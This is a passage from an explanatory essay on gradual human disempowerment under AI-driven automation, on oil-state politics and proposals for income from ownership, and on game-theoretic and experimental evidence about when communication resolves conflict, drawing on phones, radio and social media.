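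Andrew Critch tells a similar story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies automate their management and production because faster firms win business. They trade more and more with each other, until their network can run without any outside firm. Its activities become too fast and complex for people to judge or control, and it gradually uses up resources that people need to survive. The cause is competitive pressure to produce, so no person or machine has to intend the outcome. That pressure would persist even if any one company were replaced.

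A reader of Critch's post asked why a firm that served its shareholders would do this. Such a firm could automate fully, trade with the others and produce just as efficiently, then give its shareholders the proceeds to spend. Korinek and Suh model such owners. In their simulation, households still consume about 44 per cent of output after full automation and invest the rest.

The counterargument is that owners who consume may lose ground to those who reinvest everything. With the same parameters, the capital of an owner who reinvested everything would grow at a continuous rate of 40 per cent a year, compared with 18 per cent for ordinary households. If she started with 1 per cent of all capital, she would own half of it after about 21 years.

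By then, though, the other owners' wealth and consumption would both have grown about 43-fold. Their falling share would hurt them only if they and the reinvesting owner competed for something machines couldn't produce more of, such as land, or if she used her wealth to take control of the government. Critch's story depends on this kind of scarcity, because a network of firms that used only its own resources would leave people no worse off.

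It also needs an owner that always reinvests rather than consumes. A person who reinvests everything will eventually die, and her heirs may spend the money. A firm owned by other firms could reinvest indefinitely. Suppose two companies each own 90 per cent of the other, and people own the remaining 10 per cent of both. All the profits the companies pay out eventually reach people, but people have only 10 per cent of the votes on whether to pay them. Many countries restrict such arrangements. Owners' consumption therefore seems a reasonable safeguard as long as shareholders can force a company to pay dividends and can tell whether its managers, human or automated, are obeying them.

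This safeguard protects people who own something. When a shareholder in Alexander's battery company buys a yacht, the company serves a human purpose, but one that doesn't help the workers it replaced.

### A state that does not need its taxpayers

A government could tax the owners and support everyone else, but automation might also change its priorities. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people can vote or choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. As AI takes over that work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and they may then find it harder to exert influence through voting and buying. Wealthy automated firms can lobby for favourable laws and shape public opinion, which makes further automation easier.

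A ruler who cancels an election needs soldiers to clear protesters from the streets, and soldiers sometimes refuse. Police officers, tax inspectors and clerks can also slow down an order they think is wrong. Automated replacements would remove this check even if the constitution stayed the same. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that requires only many separate decisions to replace people with something cheaper or more capable. It doesn't assume that any AI system seeks power or that capabilities suddenly jump.

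Taxes show how much a population's leverage could shrink. In the example at the start of the section, suppose the government takes 30 per cent of wages and 15 per cent of capital income:

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Tax from wages** | 18 | 18 |
| **Tax from capital** | 6 | 141 |
| **Share of revenue from wages** | 75% | 11% |

The government is far richer after automation and could easily afford to help people. But a general strike that once cost it three-quarters of its revenue would now cost it about a tenth, as long as the machines kept running.

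Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that a government or company that earns its money from AI gets little back from spending on schools, hospitals or roads for people whose work it doesn't need. They compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens worse than countries that depend on a broad range of taxpayers.

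*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios, including one by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. This assumption is demanding because people losing their jobs would still have votes and could strike for much of the transition, and building data centres requires local permits, electricity and construction workers. If voters blocked enough projects, automation might slow before they lost the power to block it. Competition works against such efforts, though, since a country that slowed down alone might fall behind its rivals.

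*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual disempowerment as a flowchart in which people lose their jobs to AI and then can't afford to survive. The second step doesn't automatically follow from the first, because transfer payments could support people who lose their jobs. According to the paper, much of the risk management will therefore consist of controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

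### What oil states reveal

The comparison with oil can draw on decades of research on oil states. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for differences such as income, and that the pattern also held outside the Middle East. He tested several explanations: that governments with oil revenue could keep taxes low and buy support, that they could pay for stronger security forces, and that growth based on oil might fail to bring the education and specialised jobs that help people organise.

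Such comparisons can mislead if oil-rich countries differ from others in ways that researchers haven't measured. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) compared each country with its own past, using data going back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. In many of their tests, resources even seemed to help democracy.

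Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that oil's effect on democracy changed in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised their oil industries and started collecting the money themselves. Haber and Menaldo had analysed the periods before and after this change together. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely only after the change.

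If Andersen and Ross are right, oil in the ground matters less than who receives the income from it. That distinction matters for AI because AI profits go first to private companies, many of them in one or two countries. A government that owned the main AI systems would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. A government that taxed many competing AI companies would depend on their owners, who might limit its power but wouldn't necessarily share everyone else's interests. The evidence mostly concerns dictatorships that stayed in power, so it is a weaker guide to whether sudden wealth would undermine an established democracy.

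Norway is the usual example of a democracy that stayed healthy after finding oil. It had universal suffrage, strong parties and a competent civil service long before the first large discovery in 1969. The government saves its oil revenue in a fund that invests abroad, and under a 2001 rule it aims to spend only about as much as the fund is expected to earn. It still collects high taxes from its citizens, who therefore have reason to watch how it spends them.

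Norway's success suggests that it matters whether institutions are strong before oil money arrives. But no oil state has shown what happens when a government needs almost nobody. Norwegians kept working, and their government still needs them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even Gulf states with enormous oil revenues need people to do most jobs, though many of those people are foreigners without a vote.

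Retired people rarely work or serve in armies, yet rich democracies pay them generous pensions, partly because they vote and partly because many workers expect to retire themselves. In an automated economy, people living on transfers would be a large majority, so they could easily win any fair election. But they would have little to withhold from a government that stopped holding fair elections.

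### Ownership, transfers and work that stays human

Cheap goods would let people live well on small incomes, unless the things that stayed scarce became too expensive. Suppose a household earns $600 a week and spends half on rent and half on manufactured goods. If automation cuts the price of the goods by 90 per cent, the household's weekly costs fall to $330. If rents also double because wealthy owners bid for land, those costs rise to $630, which is more than the household earns.

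Lasting demand for human services could keep wages up. In the example, total output is 1,000 after automation, so if people spent 6 per cent of their income on work that only a person could do, the wage bill would stay at 60. At 20 per cent, it would more than triple. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Restrepo doubts that many services are like this. He asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if a team of tireless, superhuman ones were always available. The answer may vary between services, and it would determine whether his ceiling on pay applies.

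Societies could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Enough of them could keep labour scarce and wages rising even if machines could do everything. Reserving jobs such as judge, police officer and soldier would also have a political benefit, because the people in them could still refuse an order. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation could benefit workers considerably, though society would give up a growing share of its potential output.

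The remaining proposals give people an income that doesn't depend on work. Restrepo mentions a universal income, as well as treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. In the example, a fund that owned 6.4 per cent of all capital would earn 60 a year, enough to replace every wage. Building up the fund before most of the growth would be cheaper, but perhaps not by much, because share prices rise once investors expect a boom.

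Taxing capital avoids the need to buy shares, but it discourages investment. In Korinek and Suh's model of a fully automated economy, a 10 per cent tax on the net return to capital would reduce growth from 18 to 16 per cent a year. After 20 years, output would be about a third lower than without the tax, though still around 25 times its starting level. Owners might also move their computers to countries with lower taxes.

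Drago and Laine want to prevent AI catastrophes by technical means, spread AI widely enough that ordinary people remain economically useful, and make institutions more democratic. Spreading AI would preserve more of people's leverage than an income from the state would. But if Restrepo is right, giving someone an AI assistant won't keep her work valuable for long, because the assistant could soon do it without her. She would still earn an income if she owned the computer the assistant runs on.

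How a government distributes the income could therefore matter as much as the amount. A public fund that the government controls gives it the kind of revenue that seems to have helped dictators after the 1970s. Shares held in individual accounts would leave less money in officials' hands, and a government that wanted the shares back would have to confiscate property from millions of people. To keep a few owners from acquiring most of the shares, the law could let people spend the dividends but not sell the shares.

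## When talking resolves a conflict: theory and experiments

The farms on the lake, the firms that lay off each other's customers and the states in an AI race could all do better by agreeing, so an obvious remedy is to talk. Talk that is free and binds nobody is called cheap talk. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) also defines it as having no direct effect on anyone's payoff. It can only change what people believe, so it helps only if those beliefs affect what they want to do.

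### What a promise can change

In the two-farm prisoner's dilemma, a farm earns $100 more without a filter even if it fully believes its neighbour's promise to filter. Cheap talk therefore changes nothing between selfish players who meet only once. It can matter when they deal with each other repeatedly, because a farm can punish a broken promise later.

In the coordination version, a farm will filter if it thinks its neighbour is at least 75 per cent likely to do the same, and a promise from the neighbour can give it that confidence. The farm has good reason to believe the promise, because a neighbour that planned to leave its filter off would earn $600 whether or not the farm filtered, and so would gain nothing by lying.

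Talk can help even players who disagree about which equilibrium is best. Suppose two firms must settle on a common plug. The firm whose design they adopt earns 2 and the other earns 1, but both earn 0 if their choices differ. Without talk, they may end up in the equilibrium where both choose at random and each expects to earn only two-thirds. If only one firm can speak, it announces its own design and the other does best by adopting it.

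If both firms can speak, they can choose a design by lottery. Each names heads or tails at the same moment, and they adopt the first firm's design if the answers match and the second's if they don't. As long as one firm answers at random, the other can't change the odds. Each expects to earn 1.5, and neither gains by ignoring the result. Aumann and Hart prove more generally that a long conversation can produce outcomes that a single message can't, even when one side knows more than the other.

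### Aumann's example

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that promises can be uninformative even in some coordination games. His example has these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A defects** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both players cooperating is an equilibrium, and so is both defecting. If B cooperates with probability *p*, A expects 9*p* from cooperating and 7 + *p* from defecting, so A does better by cooperating only when *p* is above 7/8. A promise from B would have to make A that confident. But B wants A to cooperate whatever B plans to do, since A's cooperation raises B's payoff from 0 to 9 if B cooperates and from 7 to 8 if B defects. B would make the same promise in both cases, so Aumann concluded that A learns nothing from it.

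The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin suspected that talk would work anyway. If B expects A to believe B's promise, B earns 9 by keeping it and only 8 by breaking it. Farrell added that Aumann's objection might be weaker if B speaks before choosing a move than if B chooses first.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both ideas with students in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners, using Aumann's payoffs and two less risky variations. In some sessions, one player in each pair could first mark on a slip of paper which move she intended to make. Charness also reversed the order for one of the variations, and ran a prisoner's dilemma for comparison:

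| | Speakers who promised to cooperate | Promises kept | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination games, no messages** | – | – | 16% |
| **Coordination games, message first** | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| **Coordination game, move first** | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, message first** | 79% | 10% | 2% |

The promises carried information in the coordination games, contrary to Aumann's argument. Students simply feeling bound by what they had written cannot explain this, because they broke nine in ten of their promises in the prisoner's dilemma.

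With Aumann's own payoffs, speakers kept 79 of 89 promises, or 88.8 per cent. That was just above the 87.5 per cent needed to make trusting them worthwhile. If speakers had broken two more promises, defection would have been the better reply.

The experiments also supported Farrell's point about order, although standard theory gives no obvious reason for it. Charness suggests that a message sent after the move draws attention to the speaker's interest in sending it. In the sessions where the message followed the move, two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time and two soon stopped almost completely, so the average cooperation rate of 38 per cent does not represent either pair.

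Other evidence gives more support to Aumann. Charness reports an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players sent messages. In one game, as on the lake, a defector earned the same whatever the other player did. After both players had promised to cooperate, 96 per cent of choices were cooperative. In another game, as in Aumann's example, a defector gained if the other player cooperated, and 50 per cent of choices were cooperative after the same promises. When Charness ran the second game in Barcelona with messages from only one player, both cooperated 84 per cent of the time. Two-way messages may be harder to interpret, or the students may have had different expectations of each other, but Charness reaches no firm conclusion.

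Aumann seems to have identified a real weakness in such promises but overstated it. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* supports the broader idea that incentives affect credibility. It compared messages with information about a partner's previous move in three games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Messages worked better when players had reason to believe them. Otherwise, information about the previous move worked better.

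### Why conversation works better than it should

Two minutes of conversation can raise cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma much more than a mark on a slip of paper did in Barcelona, where the effect was small. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports an experiment in which Dutch participants played a prisoner's dilemma once. Two cooperators earned 8 each and two defectors 4 each, while a lone defector earned 12 and left the other with nothing. Defecting therefore earned a player 4 more, whatever the other player did.

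Among people who met their partner only after choosing, 21 per cent cooperated. Meeting in silence for ten seconds beforehand raised this only slightly. When partners could talk for two minutes but could not say anything that might turn out to be a lie, such as a promise, 43 per cent cooperated. When they could say anything, 77 per cent did. Most people who promised to cooperate kept their word, even though they would never deal with that partner again in the experiment.

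Many people are willing to cooperate if they expect their partner to. Suppose a player would give up 6 to avoid the guilt of cheating someone who cooperated. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 6 to her, less than the 8 she gets if they both cooperate. For her, the prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game, and she will cooperate if she thinks her partner is at least two-thirds likely to do so. A conversation that raises her estimate from 21 to 77 per cent would therefore lead her to cooperate.

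He and colleagues attribute about 74 per cent of the increase in cooperation to people judging whether their partner was cooperative, and the rest to their reluctance to break a promise. Participants could predict their partners' choices to some extent, but conversation also seems to have changed how people behaved. Without prior contact, participants whom a separate test classed as selfish cooperated much less than others, and this difference shrank or disappeared when partners met first. The split between the two causes also relies on participants' stated beliefs, and they were not paid for accuracy.

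Decades of experiments show that people generally cooperate more when they can communicate. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of them and concluded that the assumption of pure self-interest fails most badly in explaining the role of language. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average, with an effect of 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who has talked face to face cooperates more than about 89 per cent of people who have not communicated. For written messages, the figure is about 68 per cent. Balliet also found larger effects in larger groups.

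*Institutions and Cooperation*, a newer analysis by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, used 191 estimates from 76 studies that compared play with and without communication. The average effect of communication on cooperation was 0.46, somewhat below the 0.60 for letting players punish each other. The lower average may partly reflect greater use of typed messages. The effects varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a reduction of 0.69 to an increase of 1.62.

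Talk helped more when the players' interests conflicted more, perhaps because those players cooperated less to begin with and had more room to improve. But the participants were mostly strangers playing for small sums, and someone who gives up €4 to keep a promise might not give up a company's market share. The results therefore don't show that severe conflicts are easy to settle by talking.

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested how talk and fines affect groups sharing a resource that they could overuse, like the fishery. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, some could only fine each other, and some could talk once and then impose fines. Talk raised earnings even without fines, and repeated talk raised them more. Fines alone helped much less because players used up much of the gain punishing each other. Groups that talked and chose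 their own system of fines did best. Talking gave them a shared plan, so members knew what they were punishing.

### When talking makes a fight worse

In these experiments, the people who needed to cooperate could talk to each other. In a contest between groups, talking within each group can instead help it compete harder.

Suppose two teams compete for a prize worth 60 to each member of the winning team. A team's effort is the lowest effort among its members, and its chance of winning is its share of the two teams' combined effort. Each member pays for her own effort, so any effort above her team's lowest is wasted.

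Without talk, members may fear that somebody will hold back, and both teams may settle at an effort of 5. Each player then wins half the time and expects to gain 25. If the members of team A can talk, they can all move to 12.3, their best reply to an effort of 5. But team B's members can do the same if they can talk, and when both teams are well organised they end up at 15. The table gives each player's expected gain, with team A's first:

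| | B's members talk | B's members do not |
|---|---|---|
| **A's members talk** | 15, 15 | 30.4, 12.3 |
| **A's members do not** | 12.3, 30.4 | 25, 25 |

Talking within the team is a dominant strategy, so both teams do it, and everyone ends up with 15 instead of 25. Each team solves its own coordination problem, but this makes the larger contest more wasteful. If the teams agreed to make no effort and draw lots for the prize, each player could expect 30.

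In *Communication and Efficiency in Competitive Coordination Games*, Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012) ran an experiment on contests of this kind, in which the weakest member determined each group's effort. Talk within groups improved coordination but made competition more aggressive, so players earned less than they did without talk. Talk between groups made competition less aggressive and raised earnings. In their 2017 follow-up, groups voted to allow communication among their own members even though this lowered their payoffs, as predicted in the table.

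Sutter and Strassmair (2009), in *Communication, Cooperation and Collusion in Team Tournaments*, found the same difference with electronic chat. Talk within teams increased effort, while talk between teams reduced it.

A truce between the teams is easier to keep when teammates can't also plan in private. In the example, a player who breaks the truce alone by trying harder achieves nothing, because her teammates' effort is still low. A private channel within the team would let them agree to break it together, so giving people more ways to talk could undo an agreement reached in public.

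An agreement to reduce effort can harm people outside it. Two teams competing to make a better product may both gain by agreeing to relax, while their customers get a worse product. Competition law restricts talk between rival firms for this reason.

### Fearon's account of war

Both sides in a war could usually do better by dividing the prize according to their chances of winning and avoiding the losses from fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational leaders sometimes fail to do this.

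Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. State A would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both would do better with any division that gives A between 50 and 70. Because such bargains exist even when both sides want the territory and no government stands above them to keep the peace, those two facts are not enough to explain a war.

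Fearon's first explanation is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Suppose B is either weak, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, or strong, with a 60 per cent chance, and only B knows which. After the cost of fighting, war is worth 10 to a weak B and 50 to a strong one. A can offer 50, which B will accept in either case, and keep 50. Or it can offer 10, which a weak B will accept, leaving A with 90. A strong B will fight instead, leaving A with an average of 30. If A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, the low offer is worth 60 to A on average, so A makes it and risks a war.

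A strong B would like to say that it is strong, but a weak B would say so too, because being believed would raise its share from 10 to 50. *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas* describes a similar problem among people deciding whether to contribute to a common project. Each has private evidence of the project's value but gains by telling the others that the evidence is good, so in equilibrium such messages can't improve their decisions. The paper notes that some people dislike lying. That might help, but governments facing a possible war can't rely on it.

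Evidence that B can't fake would solve the problem in the example. A would offer 50 to a strong B and 10 to a weak one, and neither would fight. But showing the evidence can hurt the side that shows it. Fearon discusses the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders greatly underestimated Japan's forces before the war. Japan could have tried to correct them by explaining how it expected to win, but this would have given away the plans its chances depended on.

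His second explanation is that a state may be unable to commit to a bargain, even when neither side has secrets. Suppose the territory yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and the winner of a war keeps both. A has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war now but only a 30 per cent chance next year, because B is growing stronger. Each side loses 10 by fighting, whenever the war happens.

Fighting now is worth 150 to A and 30 to B. If they wait, B will be able to insist next year on a division that leaves A with at most 40. Even if B gives A all 100 this year, A gets no more than 140 in total, so it attacks. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 100 this year and 60 next year, for totals of 160 for A and 40 for B. B can sincerely promise this today, but next year keeping the promise would leave B with 40, while fighting would be worth 60.

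Better communication doesn't help here, because A already understands B's situation perfectly. If A didn't already know about B's growth, learning of it could even cause the war, much as learning that a rival is close can make a safety race more dangerous. The two states need a way to stop B from using its future strength, such as a limit on its forces that A can enforce. A large advantage for whoever strikes first creates a similar problem, since each side then has a reason to break a peace agreement before the other does.

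Fearon also considered issues that states can't divide, such as who sits on a throne, but he thought these explained less because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues.

The main limitation of his account is that it treats each state as one rational decision-maker. A ruler who keeps the gains of victory while others die in the fighting may prefer war to any bargain. Private information is also better at explaining why wars start than why some last for years, since fighting soon reveals much about each side's strength, but the problem of broken promises can persist for as long as both sides exist.

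### Who is talking, and would they keep their word?

Whether talk will settle a conflict depends first on who can talk to whom. Competitors may be able to agree on restraint if they can talk to each other, but if they can talk only to their own side, they will probably fight in a more organised way.

Whether talking helps also depends on whether the speaker would still want to keep her promise after the others had believed it and acted on it. In the layoff trap, a firm that promises to keep its staff earns more by automating once its rivals have held back, so the promise is worth little without enforcement. In Banerjee and Wang's model, the same promise can be worth a great deal, because a firm that expects the others to keep their teams wants to keep its own. Aumann's example falls in between, because the speaker gains by keeping a promise that the others believe, but she would have made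 the same promise if she had planned to defect.

A claim about facts needs a slightly different test, which is whether the speaker would make it even if it were false. A weak state would also claim to be strong, so its rival should ask for evidence rather than another assurance.

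## What happened where communication became cheap

Until 1997, sardine fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala could not find out at sea which beach markets were short of fish. Most markets opened only from 5 to 8 a.m., so a boat could reach just one a day, and fishermen almost always sold near home. On 14 January 1997, eleven boats at Badagara found no buyers left and dumped their catch in the sea, while 27 buyers at two markets within 15 kilometres were about to leave without any fish. Jensen (2007) calculated in *The Digital Provide* that a boat at Badagara was forgoing as much as 3,400 rupees, or about $94, by not selling elsewhere.

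Jensen surveyed 300 fishing units every week from September 1996 to May 2001. Mobile phone service reached northern Kerala in three stages, in January 1997, July 1998 and May 2000, so he could compare each newly connected region with those still waiting. The table gives the average gap between the highest and lowest prices in each region's five markets, in rupees per kilogram:

| | No phones | First region connected | Second region connected | Third region connected |
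|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First region** | 7.60 | 1.86 | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| **Second region** | 8.19 | 7.30 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| **Third region** | 8.24 | 7.27 | 7.60 | 2.56 |

Prices in each region converged when phones arrived there, so a state-wide cause such as better engines is unlikely. After that, about a third of fishermen sold outside their home market on a typical day, whereas none had before. The share who could not sell their catch fell from between 5 and 8 per cent to zero. Fishermen's profits rose by 8 per cent on average and consumers paid 4 per cent less.

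Phones worked so well because the fishermen's problem was mainly matching fish with buyers. A boat with unsold fish and a buyer with none both gain from finding each other, and neither has to sacrifice anything. The fishermen's interests conflicted somewhat, because a boat that brings fish to a market lowers the price for the boats already there. But a fisherman who loses this way one day may have surplus fish to sell in another market the next. Fishermen also agreed prices by phone before landing, and because both sides wanted to protect their reputations, they rarely broke these deals.

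The gain from phones may be smaller elsewhere. Jensen notes that a phone would not help a fisherman who has to sell to a particular buyer in return for a loan, though fishermen in his survey reported no such restrictions. The Oxford Internet Institute has also asked how representative his findings are. Higher profits might not last if they attract more boats.

### Phones and armed groups

Mobile phones can help rebel commanders time attacks as well as help fishermen find buyers. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) argued in *Technology and Collective Action* that phones make it easier for armed groups to coordinate distant units and check that members are doing their share. They divided Africa into 10,674 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and compared phone coverage in 2007 with organised violence in 2008.

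Violence occurred in only 3.3 per cent of squares. In an otherwise average square without coverage, the probability of violence was about 1 per cent. Coverage raised this by about half a percentage point in the simplest model and by almost 3 points in a model that compared squares within the same country. Pierskalla and Hollenbach also followed the same squares for three years and found that gaining coverage raised the probability by about 1.2 points.

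Some of their other results are weaker. When they allowed for earlier violence in neighbouring squares, the effect was no longer statistically significant in the simpler models, but remained significant in those that accounted for differences between countries. They also tried to isolate the effect of phones using differences in the quality of national regulation, which affects how fast networks expand. This method implied that coverage raised the probability of violence by 29 percentage points. Such a large estimate suggests that regulation is also related to violence in ways other than through phone coverage.

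Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, found the opposite effect in Iraq, where new phone coverage reduced insurgent attacks. They combined the locations and starting dates of more than 2,400 phone towers with military records of 168,730 attacks between 2004 and 2009. Some towers brought coverage to new areas, while others only added capacity where phones already worked. If companies had simply built towers where they expected violence to fall, attacks should have declined around both kinds.

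Attacks declined more around towers that provided substantial new coverage. Where at least half of a tower's area was newly covered, the number of attacks per 15 days fell by 0.67 relative to the change around other towers, or about 40 per cent of the average in such areas. Roadside bombings fell clearly, even though insurgents could use phones to set off bombs. Mortar attacks, which insurgents can launch from a distance, did not fall.

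Shapiro and Weidmann think the main reason is that phones let civilians inform on insurgents more safely. Suppose an attack would do a resident 5 units of harm, and insurgents would do 100 units of harm to anyone they caught informing. If visiting an army base carries a 10 per cent risk of discovery, her expected harm from informing is 10 units, so she stays silent. If calling from home carries a 2 per cent risk, her expected harm is only 2 units, so she calls. But if soldiers act on only one tip in five, her call prevents an average of only 1 unit of harm, so she stays silent, while the insurgents still have their phones.

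Pierskalla and Hollenbach point out that American and Iraqi forces could monitor calls and respond to tips, while many African governments had less capacity to do either. This difference could reconcile the two studies. In *Coordination and security*, Shapiro and Siegel describe the same two competing effects and note that insurgents in Iraq threatened phone companies that did too little to maintain their networks, while insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked mobile communications.

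The explanation fits the findings of both studies, but neither tests it directly. Shapiro and Weidmann had no data on tips, because military intelligence is secret. Part of their evidence that tips mattered is that violence fell close to the new towers, whereas intercepted calls would have helped soldiers find insurgents over a wider area. Most of their main district-level estimates were only weakly significant, and the effect around towers was not significant when they counted only towers with at least 90 per cent new coverage. Bailard (2015) studied phones and conflict by ethnic group instead of by location and found mixed support for the mechanisms she examined.

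### Violence that nobody reported

Phones also help journalists learn about attacks. Suppose 100 attacks happen where phones work and 100 where they do not, and the press reports 60 of the first group and 40 of the second. A researcher who relied on news reports would count 50 per cent more attacks where phones work, even if phones had no effect on the number of attacks.

Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested for reporting bias in Afghanistan, where military records covered almost all insurgent attacks. International media were more likely to report attacks in places with phone coverage. Phones seemed to increase violence when he used only the attacks reported in the media, but had no effect when he used the full records. He then returned to the African data, where the apparent effect of phones shrank as he moved to more severe events. Reporting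 bias would produce this pattern, because journalists are likely to hear about a massacre whether or not there is a phone signal.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach replied in *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data* that they found no strong evidence that reporting explained their entire result. It could still explain a substantial part. Following the same squares over time does not solve the problem, because a new tower can change both how much violence occurs and how much of it reporters hear about.

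The Iraqi study is less exposed to this bias because it used military records. If phones also led civilians to report more attacks to the army, the records would understate the decline. *Cell Phone Access and Insurgent Violence*, a later study of Afghanistan, supports the Iraqi result. It compared places where the signal was just strong enough for a call with places where it was just too weak, often because of small differences in terrain. Coverage lowered the likelihood of any attack by 2 percentage points. Weidmann found no effect in the same country, but neither study found evidence that phones increased violence there.

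### Protests in bad times

The evidence that phones help people organise is stronger for protests. Manacorda and Tesei (2020) studied all of Africa from 1998 to 2012. To account for the possibility that richer or more rebellious areas might have received phones first, they used differences between places in how often lightning strikes, because lightning damages phone equipment and slows the spread of coverage.

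Phones affected protest only during economic downturns. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Liberation Technology*, when growth fell by one standard deviation, protests per person increased by 8 to 23 per cent more in an area with full coverage than in one with none. The effect was particularly strong in cities and in non-democratic countries. Manacorda and Tesei attribute the effect to phones spreading news about the economy and making people more responsive to whether their neighbours are protesting.

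The second part of this explanation describes a coordination game. A person who would be arrested if she marched alone may be safe in a crowd of thousands, so she needs to know whether others are coming. Phones let her find out, but they don't create the grievance. Easier coordination among protesters is a problem for the government, and during the 2011 uprising Egypt's government shut down the country's mobile networks.

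### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Unlike phones, which let every owner speak, radio lets a few people address everyone else. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the station RTLM encouraged its listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much the broadcasts affected participation in the violence by comparing villages that could receive the station with similar villages nearby where hills blocked the signal. He measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted in each village.

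David Yanagizawa-Drott's study of the Rwandan genocide attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10 per cent of the total, to broadcasts by the radio station RTLM. The broadcasts increased killing by both organised militias and ordinary civilians. More than half of their effect on militia violence came through neighbouring villages, which suggests that people who heard the broadcasts drew others in.

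Other researchers doubt that the station mattered this much. Scott Straus had argued in 2007, partly from interviews with convicted perpetrators, that radio set off a limited number of attacks and helped leaders coordinate, but that face-to-face pressure did more to recruit killers. Gordon Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, questioned whether researchers can infer a station's influence from where people could receive it. Reception does not show who listened, and hills may affect how easily militias could reach a village. Yanagizawa-Drott controlled for differences in terrain, but controls cannot rule out every such difference.

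The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Even by his estimate, about 90 per cent of the participation had other causes, including the officials and militias who organised the killing in person.

### Changing what people see online

Social media combine features of phones and radio. Anyone can post, but an algorithm selects which posts reach a large audience. Several experiments have tested whether changing that selection affects hostility between supporters of different political parties.

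Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change the feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They did not have the company's help. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and the extension moved these posts up or down the feed. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts became just over 2 points warmer, and those who saw more became just over 2 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate this with about three years of change in the country as a whole. Ten days is too short to show whether the effect would last or keep growing.

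Other experiments changed feeds more broadly and found no such effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that assigned about 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some issues, but switching in either direction had no significant effect on hostility between parties.

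Academic researchers had worked with Meta on similar experiments during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months and found no significant change in hostility. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the content that more than 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on hostility. Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election, and the effect on hostility was close to zero.

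These results may be consistent with Piccardi's. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but can add others, and like-minded sources often post about things other than their opponents, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly. The earlier experiments also took place near the end of a bitter campaign, when many people's opinions may have been hard to change, and Meta had introduced emergency measures that altered its normal feed.

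None of the experiments could test what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Suppose a politician writes insults because they reach a million people. If researchers hide those insults from 1,000 users, she still reaches 999,000 and has no reason to stop. If the platform hid them from everyone, she might write something else, and newspapers and rival politicians might respond differently. The null results show that a few months with a different feed did little to change individuals, but they are much weaker evidence about whether social media have made politics as a whole more hostile. Bursztyn's comparison between quitting TikTok alone and quitting together with others suggests how different individual and collective changes can be.

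### Who could reach whom

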